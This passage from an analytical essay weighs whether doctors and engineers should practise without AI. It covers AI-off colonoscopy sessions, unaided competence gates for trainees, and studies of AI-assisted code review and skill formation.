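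Better evidence is coming from two trials. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, mentions a large European trial that will measure cancers and deaths. A smaller trial, listed on Syfrah, began in March 2026 and will track advanced polyps and cancers that appear between colonoscopies. It aims to enrol 592 participants. If the ESGE's model is roughly right, only about two such cancers should occur among them even over ten years, so the trial will mostly test whether CADe prevents advanced polyps.

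### A break-even calculation

The following illustration compares the adenomas that AI-off sessions would miss with those that better-practised doctors might find. It uses the VA's 4.9 points and the 6-point fall in unaided ADR in Poland.

Suppose a unit does 100 colonoscopies. It schedules 10 without AI, the AI detector is unavailable for another 2, and the other 88 use it.

- The 10 scheduled examinations lose 4.9 points each, so doctors find an adenoma in 0.49 fewer patients (10 × 0.049).
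- If the sessions preserve 6 points of unaided ADR, doctors find one in 0.12 more patients when the detector is down (2 × 0.06).
- That leaves a shortfall of 0.37 patients. To make it up, ADR in the 88 aided examinations has to be about 0.42 points higher than it would have been without the sessions (0.37 ÷ 88).

The 6-point fall in unaided ADR is contested. The Norwegian and Japanese studies found no such fall, and the Polish doctors' rate fell although they were working without AI nearly half the time. No study shows that withholding AI prevents any of the fall. If unaided skill wasn't fading anyway, AI-off sessions mean that 0.49 fewer patients per hundred have an adenoma detected, with no skill preserved in return. If skill fades despite the sessions, the loss is larger because the gap between aided and unaided detection widens. For a doctor whose unaided ADR drops by 6 points while her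 aided ADR holds steady, ADR would be 10.9 points lower in AI-off examinations than in aided ones, or 1.09 fewer patients per hundred overall.

The result also changes a good deal with the other assumptions.

| What changes | Cost of AI-off sessions | Gain when the detector is down | Improvement needed in aided work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.42 points |
| The detector adds 8.1 points, as in the pooled trials | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.78 points |
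| The detector adds 0.7 points, as in the seven-hospital trial | 0.07 | 0.12 | None |
| The sessions preserve 3 points | 0.49 | 0.06 | 0.49 points |
| The unit schedules 5 examinations without AI | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.13 points |

In most of these cases, outages alone don't justify the sessions. The sessions are worthwhile only if practising without the detector also makes doctors better with it. A gain of 0.42 points would be enough, which is 7 per cent of the 6 points the sessions are supposed to preserve. The hypothetical endoscopist in the first section lost ten patients per hundred unaided and two aided, so 20 per cent of her unaided loss carried over to her aided work. At that rate, the benefits of the sessions would far exceed the harm, but nobody has measured the real rate.

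Small risks per patient add up in a large system. The VA does about 240,000 colonoscopies a year. If it did a tenth of them without AI, doctors would find no adenoma in nearly 1,200 patients a year in whom they would have found one with AI. Under the ESGE's model, that might lead to about 26 more cancers over ten years, with the same enormous uncertainty as before.

### Today's patient and tomorrow's

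The calculation gives every patient equal weight, but doctors have a particular duty to the patient they are examining. That patient came to have her own bowel checked and would reasonably object to a worse examination for the sake of strangers.

A patient whose colonoscopy is done without AI may herself benefit later if the practice keeps up her doctor's skills, since more than a quarter of patients in the ESGE's model need another colonoscopy within ten years. But she might see a different doctor next time, or a growth missed today might become a problem before she returns.

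Supporters can also point out that medicine already lets trainees practise on real patients. A trainee may do a procedure less well than her supervisor would, but hospitals accept this because otherwise there would eventually be no competent doctors. Withholding AI exposes patients to a similar risk for a similar reason. However, a trainee has a supervisor in the room who can point out a missed growth or take over, whereas in an AI-off session the hospital has turned off the system that could catch what the doctor misses. It is also clear that trainees learn by doing procedures, but it is an open question whether experienced doctors need AI-off sessions to stay competent. The analogy would be much closer if a colleague watched the screen during these sessions, although that would double the staff time.

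How much future patients could gain also depends on the AI. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) argues that the practical danger of deskilling depends on how likely the AI is to fail, for how long, and how important and urgent the procedure is. Screening colonoscopies are rarely urgent, so if the detector breaks, a unit can rebook patients for the following week if they haven't yet taken the laxatives. A radiologist reading an emergency scan can't wait, so the case for preserving her unaided skill is stronger.

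According to the same paper, AI is likely to become more reliable, which would make doctors' older skills matter less. As detectors improve, each patient who goes without one would also miss out on more benefit. So a quota that is acceptable this year may not be in five years, even if the doctors don't change.

The paper also suggests that exercising a skill may have value in itself. A doctor may reasonably want time without the software for that reason, but it is a poor reason for her patient to accept a higher chance of a missed adenoma.

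### Does expert disagreement make it acceptable?

Clinical equipoise means real disagreement among experts about which of two treatments is better. It is a common justification for randomised trials, since doctors aren't knowingly giving any patient the worse treatment.

Expert panels reached different conclusions about CADe in 2025, so a doctor who left the detector off was within the range of respectable opinion. *Computer aided detection and diagnosis of polyps in adult patients undergoing colonoscopy* (2025), a guideline from a panel convened by the BMJ, suggested against routine use because the benefits were small and uncertain while many patients would face extra follow-up. The ESGE's panel used the same evidence and voted 13 to 6 in favour. Both panels called their recommendations weak. The American Gastroenterological Association (AGA) made no recommendation.

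The VA results have since made it harder to doubt that CADe finds more adenomas, but experts can still disagree about whether it prevents enough cancers to justify the follow-up. That disagreement is a better argument for a trial of AI-off sessions than for a quota in routine care. Patients may lose a benefit in either case, but a trial lets doctors find out whether the sessions work, which a hospital can't learn from a quota if it doesn't measure the results.

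A hospital that uses the detector on 90 per cent of its patients has presumably decided that it helps, so it can't consistently cite other people's doubts about the software to justify withholding it from the other 10 per cent.

### Who draws the AI-off day

Choosing AI-off days by lottery gives patients an equal chance of being seen without AI, as long as they can't learn the dates in advance. If a hospital always turned the detector off on Tuesdays, patients who knew would book another day, leaving the Tuesday slots to those who didn't. And if the unit saw people from an outlying town only on Tuesdays, they would miss out every time. Drawing random dates at short notice would avoid both problems.

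A hospital might instead choose patients who benefit less from AI. The VA's detectors helped men and women, people of different races, and rural and urban patients about equally, but they helped older patients somewhat more. Younger patients also have fewer adenomas to miss. Reserving AI-off sessions for them would reduce misses, but doctors would get less practice at finding adenomas. A younger patient also has more years in which a missed adenoma could become cancer.

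A hospital also can't avoid disadvantaging patients by limiting the AI-free sessions to its best endoscopists. Dominitz told GI & Hepatology News that he had expected computer-aided detection (CADe) to help doctors with low adenoma detection rates more, but the gain was similar at every level, even among doctors who already found adenomas in over 65 per cent of patients. Still, a patient of one of those doctors is better off without CADe than a patient of a weak endoscopist is with it.

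Without the detector, the weakest doctors could fall below an accepted minimum. Among VA endoscopists whose ADR started below 40 per cent, 55 per cent of those at facilities with CADe reached that benchmark, compared with 20 per cent at control facilities. These doctors may need unaided practice most, but their patients are also most at risk from it, so archived cases would be a better place for them to start.

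The Dutch cancer figures suggest that which doctor patients get already matters more than the 4.9 points, and few hospitals tell patients their doctor's ADR. But this is a stronger argument for telling patients about doctors' ADRs than for adding another source of bad luck.

### Consent, and why the Polish trial didn't ask for it

Patients in the ACCEPT trial didn't give individual consent. Budzyń and colleagues explain that the detector was a routinely approved, minimally invasive device, and that the trial studied how to deliver a health service and aimed to improve the quality of cancer screening. The patients whose records showed the fall in ADR were not screening participants, but the automatic switch applied to them too. The researchers considered this ethically acceptable because colonoscopy with and without AI were both part of routine care.

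The device's approval and safety are reasons not to worry about patients who get it, but they have little bearing on those who don't. The argument from routine care does cover patients who go without, but it would fail if CADe were shown to prevent cancers and most hospitals adopted it. An unaided colonoscopy would then depart from normal care, and patients could reasonably expect someone to ask them first.

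AI-off sessions are harder to defend on these grounds than the trial was, even before any such proof. A Polish patient examined on a non-AI day in December 2021 got the same kind of examination as every patient at that centre had a month earlier. The VA has since decided to buy detectors for all its facilities, so a veteran examined on an AI-off day would get less than the VA's normal equipment provides. ACCEPT also withheld the software to find out whether it helps, whereas a hospital running AI-off sessions already believes it does.

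Hatherley (2024) argues in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning systems to patients?* that doctors needn't tell patients they use AI. He considers arguments for disclosure based on risk, patients' rights, what is material to patients' decisions and patients' autonomy, and finds none convincing. But switching AI off so that doctors can practise without it is different from using it, because the hospital is acting for the benefit of someone other than the patient. A patient who has no interest in her doctor's software might still want to know that.

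Hatherley also warns that compulsory disclosure could give people a way to avoid accountability for harm. Similarly, a hospital could treat a signed form as permission to miss adenomas, when it should still check how many its unaided doctors miss.

Asking patients is practical, since a booking clerk or a letter could explain that the doctor will work without the detector that day and offer another date. Nobody knows how many would choose to switch. The ESGE's panel believed that most well-informed patients would want CADe and the BMJ's panel believed that most wouldn't, but neither had found a relevant study of what patients wanted from it. Bretthauer and colleagues add that a weak recommendation normally calls for doctors and patients to decide together. A fixed schedule of AI-off days takes that decision away from both.

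Asking patients for consent makes the sessions without AI less useful as a test. Patients who agree may be younger or healthier than those who refuse, so a doctor's unaided adenoma detection rate could look low because her patients had fewer adenomas.

### What happens if AI becomes the standard of care

A patient who sues over a missed growth generally has to show that the doctor's care fell below what a competent colleague would have given, and that this caused the harm. The details vary by country. Under the 2025 guidelines, it would be hard to argue that leaving the detector off is substandard care. The AGA told clinicians they "should not feel obligated to use CADe", though it encouraged them to start using it as the systems improve.

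That protection could weaken as more hospitals buy detectors. The VA has about 155 endoscopy units, and once a system that size treats the software as normal equipment, a lawyer can more easily argue that a competent doctor would have switched it on. The World Endoscopy Organization has issued a consensus statement with liability as one of its main subjects, according to ACP's *Statement offers pragmatic foundation on use of AI in GI endoscopy* (2025).

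AI-off sessions might be especially awkward to defend in court. It is normally hard to prove that software would have caught a missed growth, but if the hospital keeps a recording, an expert can run the detector on it and see whether it marks the growth. The hospital would then have to explain that it had the software, believed it worked, and turned it off to keep its staff in practice. Evidence that AI-off sessions protect patients overall would greatly help the hospital's defence, but none exists so far.

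A manager who makes sessions without AI compulsory should also decide beforehand who is responsible for the consequences. It would be unfair to leave a doctor personally liable for a growth she missed because her employer had removed the AI.

### Practice that doesn't cost the patient the AI

These objections mostly disappear if doctors can practise working unaided without any patient losing the AI's help. This is easy with mammograms and other stored images, because the radiologist can read the image alone first and then look at the same image again with the AI's marks.

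A colonoscopy is harder because the view disappears as the camera moves. If the detector gives no alerts until the doctor has finished looking, the growth it then marks may be half a metre behind the camera. The doctor could go through the bowel again with the detector on, as researchers do to measure how many adenomas doctors miss. But inspection took about ten minutes on average in the trials that Bretthauer and colleagues cite, so a second pass could nearly double that part of the examination and prolong the patient's discomfort.

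A short delay might work better. In Troya and colleagues' experiment, people took about three seconds to spot a polyp on video, while the detector took 1.2 seconds. Software that waited five seconds before showing a box would give the doctor a chance to find most polyps herself. It would also have to show her a still picture of anything it had detected that had since left the screen, so she could go back for it. This would need safety testing, because a marked polyp may still be hard to find again.

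Doctors may already get a little unaided practice while inserting the camera. Lui and colleagues note that doctors at the Hong Kong hospital typically switched the detector on only when they began to withdraw it. A doctor could deliberately look for growths during insertion, then check with the detector's help during withdrawal. She would see less during insertion than in a proper search because she would be concentrating mostly on steering.

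Practice on archived videos and simulators itself puts no patient at risk, but it takes time that doctors could spend on examinations. Suppose an hour of practice displaces two colonoscopies. At the VA's detection rates, about one of those two patients would have an adenoma, which doctors would now find later. In twenty examinations without AI, doctors would miss an adenoma in about one patient. A few weeks' delay does much less harm than a miss, so practice outside the clinic is still better for patients, provided the unit rebooks them promptly.

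If a hospital decides that it needs live AI-off sessions anyway, it could run the detector over the recordings the same evening. The doctor would learn what she had missed; the Polish non-AI days were not set up to provide this feedback. The hospital would also learn which patients had gone home with a growth, and it would have to tell them and offer a second colonoscopy. Someone would need to check the detector's marks before any patients were called back, since half the VA endoscopists surveyed thought the detector gave too many false alarms.

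## Should trainees prove unaided competence first?

An experienced endoscopist practises without a detector to keep a skill she already has, but a trainee who has had the detector on since her first colonoscopy may never have developed that skill. The trainee's hospital has no earlier record of her unaided performance, so it can't check whether that performance has fallen. It has to compare her with a fixed standard or with trainees who learned without AI.

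A trainee who has mostly seen growths with a box already drawn around them is also in a weaker position when the software is wrong. She has much less experience to judge its marks by than an expert who has found thousands of growths herself. And while an occasional unaided session might keep an expert in practice, it would be a very slow way to learn the skill from nothing.

### How a competence gate could work

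A hospital that wants to withhold AI from trainees until they show they are competent without it must first decide which skill to test, what counts as a pass, who judges it, what AI access trainees get after passing, and whether to test them again later.

The adenoma detection rate (ADR) is the obvious standard for colonoscopy, but a beginner can meet it while missing many adenomas if enough of her patients have them. Altal, Jadallah and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, give the minimum ADR for good screening as 25 per cent in Europe and 35 per cent in the United States. Yamaguchi, Shimoda and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of an artificial intelligence‐aided endoscopic diagnosis system on improving endoscopy quality*, studied six Japanese trainees who had each done no more than 20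 colonoscopies. Without AI assistance, the trainees found an adenoma in 61.0 per cent of patients, many of whom had come because of a positive stool test, but missed 39 per cent of the adenomas present.

Yamaguchi and colleagues knew this because an expert examined each stretch of bowel again after the trainee, without having watched her or heard what she found. In the patients examined without the detector, the experts found 272 adenomas, of which the trainees had missed 105. A hospital could build a gate on the same method. (The thresholds here are only for illustration.)

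1. The trainee examines 40 patients with the detector off.
2. An expert who hasn't seen her do it examines each stretch of bowel again and counts what she missed.
3. She passes if she missed no more than 25 per cent of the adenomas, and if the expert rates how well she exposes the bowel wall at 3 or more on a four-point scale.
4. After passing, she may use the detector, at first with a supervisor present.
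5. A year later, she repeats the test with fewer patients. If she fails, she goes back to working without the detector under supervision.

If adenomas were as common as in the Japanese trial, 40 patients would have about 92 in total. A trainee with a true miss rate of 39 per cent would then have less than a 1 in 100 chance of passing. The chance would be about 1 in 6 with a miss rate of 30 per cent, and about 9 in 10 with a miss rate of 20 per cent. These figures treat every adenoma as a separate test, so the real ones would be a little less clear-cut. Detecting a 6-point fall in a doctor's ADR took 825 colonoscopies in each period. A second look needs far fewer because it counts the misses directly.

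If each second look takes ten minutes, 40 of them take nearly seven hours of an expert's time. The patients benefit, though, since the expert can remove whatever the trainee missed. A bigger weakness is that trainees know somebody is about to check their work. Yamaguchi and colleagues suspect that this made their trainees, who spent an average of 13 minutes looking, search more carefully. Passing the gate would show that a trainee can find adenomas when she is trying hard, but not necessarily that she does so in routine practice.

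### Why make trainees wait?

An editorial published with the Veterans Affairs study, which Calafiore quotes, warns that a detector could be a crutch for trainees, who might fail to develop the skill without anyone noticing until the detector was gone. It also questions whether and when trainees should have one, because the balance of risk and benefit is uncertain. A gate makes a missing skill easier to notice, since trainees can't rely on the software's findings to pass it.

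*No Struggle, No Mastery*, a JAMA article by Keren, Desai and West (2026), makes a related argument in its title. In colonoscopy, the struggle would be searching a stretch of bowel wall and sometimes missing what is there. A detector can cut this search short because it usually marks a growth before a trainee has had time to find it.

In *When AI Meets Expertise*, Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists who had used an AI polyp detector, and their findings give some support to the worry. Early-career doctors tended to respond to every alert, even for tiny polyps that may not matter. Mid-career doctors searched for themselves and consulted the alerts selectively, and most late-career doctors stopped using the detector. The early-career doctors may have been deferring to the detector because they couldn't yet judge its alerts, but 13 interviews can't show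 whether this slowed their learning.

People may also need some skill to benefit from AI at all. According to a news summary of Abdulnour and colleagues' review, *Educational Strategies for Supervision of AI Use*, combining human and AI reasoning improves performance when clinicians have strong baseline skills. This supports teaching the basics first, but it doesn't establish how strong a trainee's skills must be before she gets the tool.

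Staged access is a milder version of the same idea. Trainees might start with the detector off, later use it for half their patients, and eventually decide for themselves when to use it. *Questions on AI in education*, a newsletter from the University of Wisconsin School of Medicine and Public Health, favours something like this for students, with protected time early in training for solving problems, alongside lessons in using AI.

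### What trainees do with a detector

The main argument against waiting is that trainees with a detector find more adenomas in the patients they are treating now. Altal and colleagues pooled five randomised trials, four of them in doctors still in training: those by Yao and colleagues in China, Yamaguchi and colleagues in Japan, Chang and colleagues in the United States, and Lau, Ho and colleagues in Hong Kong. Lau, Ho and colleagues first presented their trial at a conference, as *Effect of real‐time computer‐aided polyp detection system (ENDOAID) on adenoma detection*.

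| Trial | Trainees | ADR with detector | ADR without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | 8 novices | 20.7% | 16.2% |
| Yamaguchi and colleagues | 6, with 0–20 colonoscopies each | 58.4% | 61.0% |
| Lau and colleagues | 22, with fewer than 500 each | 57.5% | 44.5% |
| Chang and colleagues | 16, from first to third year of specialist training | 40.5% | 34.9% |

Only the Hong Kong result is statistically significant on its own. The pooled gain across the four trials is 6.2 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.9 to 11.5). Two of the trials reported on the right side of the bowel, where cancers more often turn up after a colonoscopy has missed something, and the gain there was 9.0 points. The Japanese trainees did not find adenomas in more patients when they used the detector, but they missed 25.6 per cent of adenomas with it and 38.6 per cent without it.

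Requiring trainees to prove unaided competence first might also withhold the software from those who gain most. *Artificial Intelligence in Digestive Endoscopy Training*, a review by the team behind the Hong Kong trial, reports a relative rise in ADR of 58 per cent among the least experienced trainees and 36 per cent among the intermediate group. (The review's figure for all trainees is 41 per cent, but the raw rates in the table give 29 per cent, so these percentages probably include a statistical adjustment.) However, Altal and colleagues find no consistent link between experience and benefit across the trials.

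None of these trials tested the trainees afterwards without the detector, and such a test could not have shown much about learning anyway. The researchers assigned the detector by patient, or in Chang's trial by room and day, so the same trainees worked both with it and without it. To find out whether the detector helps or harms learning, researchers would have to assign it to some trainees and not to others. Yamaguchi and colleagues also had experts score the trainees' competence, and the trainees did slightly better with the detector at identifying and locating growths, but they earned those higher scores while the software was helping them.

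One result from the Hong Kong trial may be a sign of mis-skilling. The trainees' rate of removing harmless tissue was 52.1 per cent with the detector and 35.0 per cent without it. The trial can't show whether anyone carried this habit into unaided work.

Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, come closer to testing what trainees learn. They looked back at 6,000 colonoscopies that six Polish endoscopists did independently after their initial training. Some had trained with a detector and others without one. Those who had trained with it had an adenoma detection rate 5.3 points higher (confidence interval 2.9 to 7.6) and spent 0.8 minutes longer inspecting the bowel. Perhaps the detector taught them to look more carefully.

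They may also have been more careful to begin with. ADR varies so much between doctors that two groups drawn from six people could easily differ by 5 points, even with thousands of patients. The comparison is also evidence of unaided skill only if the detector was off in the later colonoscopies, which is unclear from the study's summary. Pedersen and colleagues did test less experienced Norwegian doctors after taking the detector away, and found no significant change from their starting level. Those doctors had learned the basics before they got the detector, so the result is more reassuring about staged access than about starting with AI on the first day.

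### What waiting would cost

The downside of requiring unaided competence first depends mostly on how long trainees take to reach it. Altal and colleagues cite a study in which trainees' miss rates fell below 25 per cent only after about 450 colonoscopies. In Chang's trial, the typical American trainee had done 84 in the first year of specialist training, 327 in the second and 468 in the third. Requiring a miss rate below 25 per cent would therefore keep the detector from an average trainee until about the final year.

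If the detector would have added 6.2 percentage points to her ADR throughout, she would find no adenoma in about 28 patients (450 × 0.062) in whom she would have found one with AI. A supervisor watching closely would catch some of these. The trials also found no difference in how often doctors detected advanced adenomas, though the numbers were too small to rule out a difference.

Suppose the trainee then does 300 colonoscopies a year for 30 years, or 9,000 in all. To make up for those 28 patients, the gate would have to raise her ADR over her career by only about 0.3 percentage points (28 ÷ 9,000). The required gain is small because training happens once and its benefits could last for decades. Altal and colleagues cite evidence that a trainee's ADR predicts her ADR after training and that it improves little afterward.

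In this comparison, a gate looks more worthwhile than AI-off sessions for experts, who would have to keep repeating them. But no study shows that a gate improves later performance. If trainees who start with the detector become just as good, the 28 patients would be worse off with no later benefit. Detectors may also need much less help from doctors by 2050, which would reduce the gate's benefit.

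### Giving hints instead of answers

The clearest experimental evidence of never-skilling comes from Bastani and colleagues' 2025 PNAS study of nearly 1,000 high-school mathematics students in Turkey. Some students practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, some with no AI, and the rest with a GPT-4 tutor that had teachers' guidance on each problem and instructions to give hints but withhold the answer.

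| Compared with students who had no AI | Practice problems, AI on | Later test, AI off |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher marks | 17% lower marks |
| Tutor that gave hints | 127% higher marks | About the same |

Judged by practice marks alone, both tools seemed to help a great deal. On the test, a student who would have scored 60 without AI might have scored about 50 after practising with the ordinary chatbot. Unlike the colonoscopy trials, this trial gave different tools to different students and then tested everyone unaided, so it can show that the ordinary chatbot hindered learning.

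A tutor of this kind is one alternative to a gate, since medical students could use it from the beginning. It seems to have prevented the harm, but it didn't improve the school students' test results, even though it more than doubled their practice marks.

A tutor that gives only hints would be hard to copy in a clinic. The tutor worked from problems that teachers had already solved, but nobody knows the right answer for a new patient in advance. A student who gets only a hint may get a sum wrong without harming anyone, but a doctor who gets only a hint about an adenoma could miss it and leave it in place. The students also took their test soon after a few practice sessions, while doctors train for years with supervisors who correct them.

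The idea fits archived cases much better. Software could ask a trainee radiologist which part of a scan she hasn't examined yet, and reveal the tumour only after she has given her answer. Altal and colleagues suggest something similar for live colonoscopy, where a trainee could say what kind of growth she sees before the software gives its prediction. The growth is already on the screen, so the delay shouldn't make her miss it. She would practise classifying growths, but not finding them.

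### Supervising how trainees use AI

Another option is to let trainees use AI but question them about it. Abdulnour and colleagues proposed a method for this called DEFT-AI (diagnosis, evidence, feedback, teaching and a recommendation on AI use). Ochsner's *Teaching Medicine in the Age of AI*, a set of slides for doctors who teach, presents DEFT-AI as an update of the "one-minute preceptor", a routine for brief teaching on the ward.

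Suppose a trainee sees a man with a swollen, painful calf. She asks a chatbot, which suggests a muscle strain, and she agrees. Her supervisor could then take her through the five steps.

1. Diagnosis: he asks what she thought was wrong before she consulted the chatbot, and what she typed into it. It turns out that she didn't mention the man's hip operation two weeks earlier.
2. Evidence: he asks what supports a strain and what counts against it, and whether she read any of the sources that the chatbot cited.
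3. Feedback: he asks her to work out where her own reasoning and the chatbot's differed, and which was right. She says that she had briefly thought of a blood clot but dropped the idea.
4. Teaching: he explains why recent surgery makes a clot more likely, and that a chatbot can't take account of a fact nobody gave it.
5. Recommendation: he suggests that next time she write down her own list of possible causes first, then ask the chatbot what she has left out.

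The last piece of advice is an unaided first read, so DEFT-AI can lead to unaided practice without requiring it. The American allergists' society, AAAAI (2026), recommends the method to people who train allergy specialists, to counter both deskilling and never-skilling. UCSF's *Diagnosis, Evidence, Feedback and Teaching (DEFT) AI* also presents it as a way to prevent deskilling. No trial seems to have tested whether it does.

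Asking trainees to explain their judgments relies on the supervisor knowing that they used AI. According to Ochsner's slides, residents will use AI badly and in private if senior doctors don't demonstrate their own use. The approach also suits reasoning better than perception. A trainee can explain why she suspected a strain, but she can't reliably tell her supervisor whether she would have noticed a polyp if the detector hadn't marked it. The supervisor would have to turn the detector off to find out.

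### What training bodies require

No training body seems to require trainees to reach a pass mark on a set test of unaided competence before they use AI. The ESGE has come closest, in endoscopy. Its *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* (Mori, Kopylov and colleagues) says that clinicians who use AI need basic competency in standard procedures, and 93 per cent of the experts who voted agreed. The curriculum doesn't define how to test that competency before a doctor is given the software. It also makes no recommendation on whether to introduce AI at the start of training or after the basics, because there is too little evidence.

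The curriculum acknowledges that no study directly supports the requirement for basic skills. One piece of indirect support is the Japanese trial, which Mori and colleagues cite as showing that AI raised trainees' ADR provided they had basic endoscopy skills. However, ADR in that trial was slightly lower with the detector, and the trainees were close to complete beginners.

Some specialists think it would be a mistake to make trainees prove unaided competence first. Lei, Marlicz and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding artificial intelligence literacy in endoscopy training*, would rather teach trainees to work with AI than withhold it, for example by using simulators in which the software and the trainee disagree. They compare AI detectors to scope guides, which show how the instrument is lying inside the patient. Trainees learn to combine the guide with what they see and feel, and can adapt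 when it isn't there. The comparison is encouraging, but a scope guide doesn't find growths for the trainee the way a detector does.

Mori, Kopylov and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Lei et al*, agreed that the timing needs research. They compared AI to calculators, which may have weakened people's arithmetic while freeing them for more important work. They still want to safeguard life-critical skills such as resuscitation. Robert Wachter makes a similar point about students, who according to the AAMC need to ask which old things they no longer have to learn. But even trainees who will always have a detector need to spot what it misses, and nobody has shown that they can learn to do this while it is always on.

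A trial could settle much of this by randomly assigning trainees to have the detector from the first day, to have it only after passing a test of unaided competence, or to alternate between working with and without it. Barkun and colleagues suggest that early-career doctors practise both ways. At the end of the trial, every trainee would examine patients with the detector off while an expert took a second look. Altal and colleagues call for this kind of AI-free test. They consider the effect on later unaided skill the most important open question about trainees and detectors.

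In the meantime, a hospital could let trainees use the detector for some of their patients from early on, but require them to pass the unaided test before they work without a supervisor. Far fewer patients would go without AI than if trainees had to do 450 colonoscopies before using it, and no one could finish training with a weakness that the software had hidden. The hospital would need to run a trial version of the test about halfway through training, because a trainee who first learns in her final month that she misses 40 per cent of adenomas has no time left to improve.

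## Does AI-free practice help engineers review AI-written code?

Trainee endoscopists still have to find growths themselves, even with a detector running, but many software engineers now write less code and instead decide whether to accept what an AI has written. Google said in April 2026 that AI generated 75 per cent of its new code, up from 50 per cent the previous autumn (EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, 2026). Engineers still had to approve that code. In October Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the figure "meaningless" because AI now influences all the code the company touches (Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*). Technology professionals surveyed by the company Sonar gave a lower estimate, saying that AI had written or significantly assisted an average of 42 per cent of their 2025 code.

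### Twice as many changes per reviewer

Engineers usually submit code changes as pull requests, which a colleague reads before anyone merges them into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90 per cent of them as written by AI.

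The number of pull requests tripled, partly because more people were submitting them, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

| Share of pull requests with | At first | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| A human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
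| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The total number of pull requests tripled, so a lower percentage can still mean a higher count. Reviewers commented on roughly 1.7 times as many pull requests as before (21 per cent of the new total against 39 per cent of the original one), but the number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold.

Human review looks patchy in public code too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests with no trace of AI use, and the rate for those with traces was typically about 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappears after weighting by contributor, so a few very active people may account for it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) studied another set of open-source projects and found that most pull requests written by a person with AI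 were closed without an explicit review.

### What flat revert rates can show

Engineers can revert, or undo, a merged change that causes trouble. At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly as AI use grew. The share that engineers merged drifted down from 91 to 85 per cent, which the researchers describe as essentially flat. Reverts should have become more common if reviewers had begun letting through many changes that immediately broke things. The researchers reasonably treat these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

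A low revert rate is weak evidence that people were reviewing well. Suppose a change accidentally lets one customer see another's invoices. Nobody will revert it unless someone notices the problem. If that takes a month, other code may depend on the change by then, and an engineer will probably write a fix instead of reverting it.

Bug fixes grew faster than other work. For a developer using AI as heavily as people did in April 2026, He and colleagues estimate 2.6 times as many bug-fix pull requests as before, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. They can't tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old bugs or new ones that AI had introduced. They found that developers who submitted AI-labelled changes were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a fix to the same code repository within a week, but also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature there, so these developers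 seem to have been busier in general. This comparison leaves out fixes that somebody else made.

Even if quality did hold up, human reviewers may not be the reason. The AI reviewers may have caught what people missed, or the human reviews that disappeared may never have caught much. A revert rate measures how engineers perform with AI, so it is weak evidence of their unaided skill. The same limitation applies to Google's report that rollbacks (its word for reverts) fell by a third in the four weeks after it launched Argon, its latest AI system, for its engineers. Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'* adds that the figures don't establish how much of the improvement came from AI.

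### Learning a library with and without AI

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested what engineers learn when an AI helps them write unfamiliar code. They recruited 52 people who used Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a package of ready-made code that helps a program do several things at once. Everyone had instructions, web search and up to 35 minutes for two tasks. One was to write a timer that kept printing the seconds while other parts of the program ran. Half also had a GPT-4o assistant that could write the complete solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

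The group with AI averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the group without it 67 per cent, according to Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the research. In the paper, the gap is 4.15 marks out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Over half the participants had been coding for seven years or more, although Anthropic calls them mostly junior. People without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience.

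The gap was widest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors, and narrowest on questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors (a median of three, versus one for people with AI) and had to resolve them on their own. They hadn't planned this breakdown, so it is less reliable than the overall result.

They also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

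| What people did with the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with a few questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
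| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

These groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so the more curious ones might have learned more under any approach. But the pattern fits the idea that people learn by working out what the code does, whether they or the AI wrote it. Typing the code seems to matter little, since the nine people who retyped the AI's code by hand did no better on the quiz than the nine who pasted it.

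In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, Sean Goedecke, a software engineer who blogs about the industry, accepts that people learn less when they hand a task to AI, but argues that they may still learn more overall if they get through more tasks. Someone who learns 75 per cent as much from each task would break even by doing a third more of them, and the developers in He and colleagues' study more than doubled their output. However, this assumes that small amounts of learning add up, and an engineer who half-understands two parts of a system may be less able to spot a subtle fault in either than one who fully understands a single part.

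*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes whose results differ from Shen and Tamkin's. Among its 211 participants, access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among people who had used the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had access.

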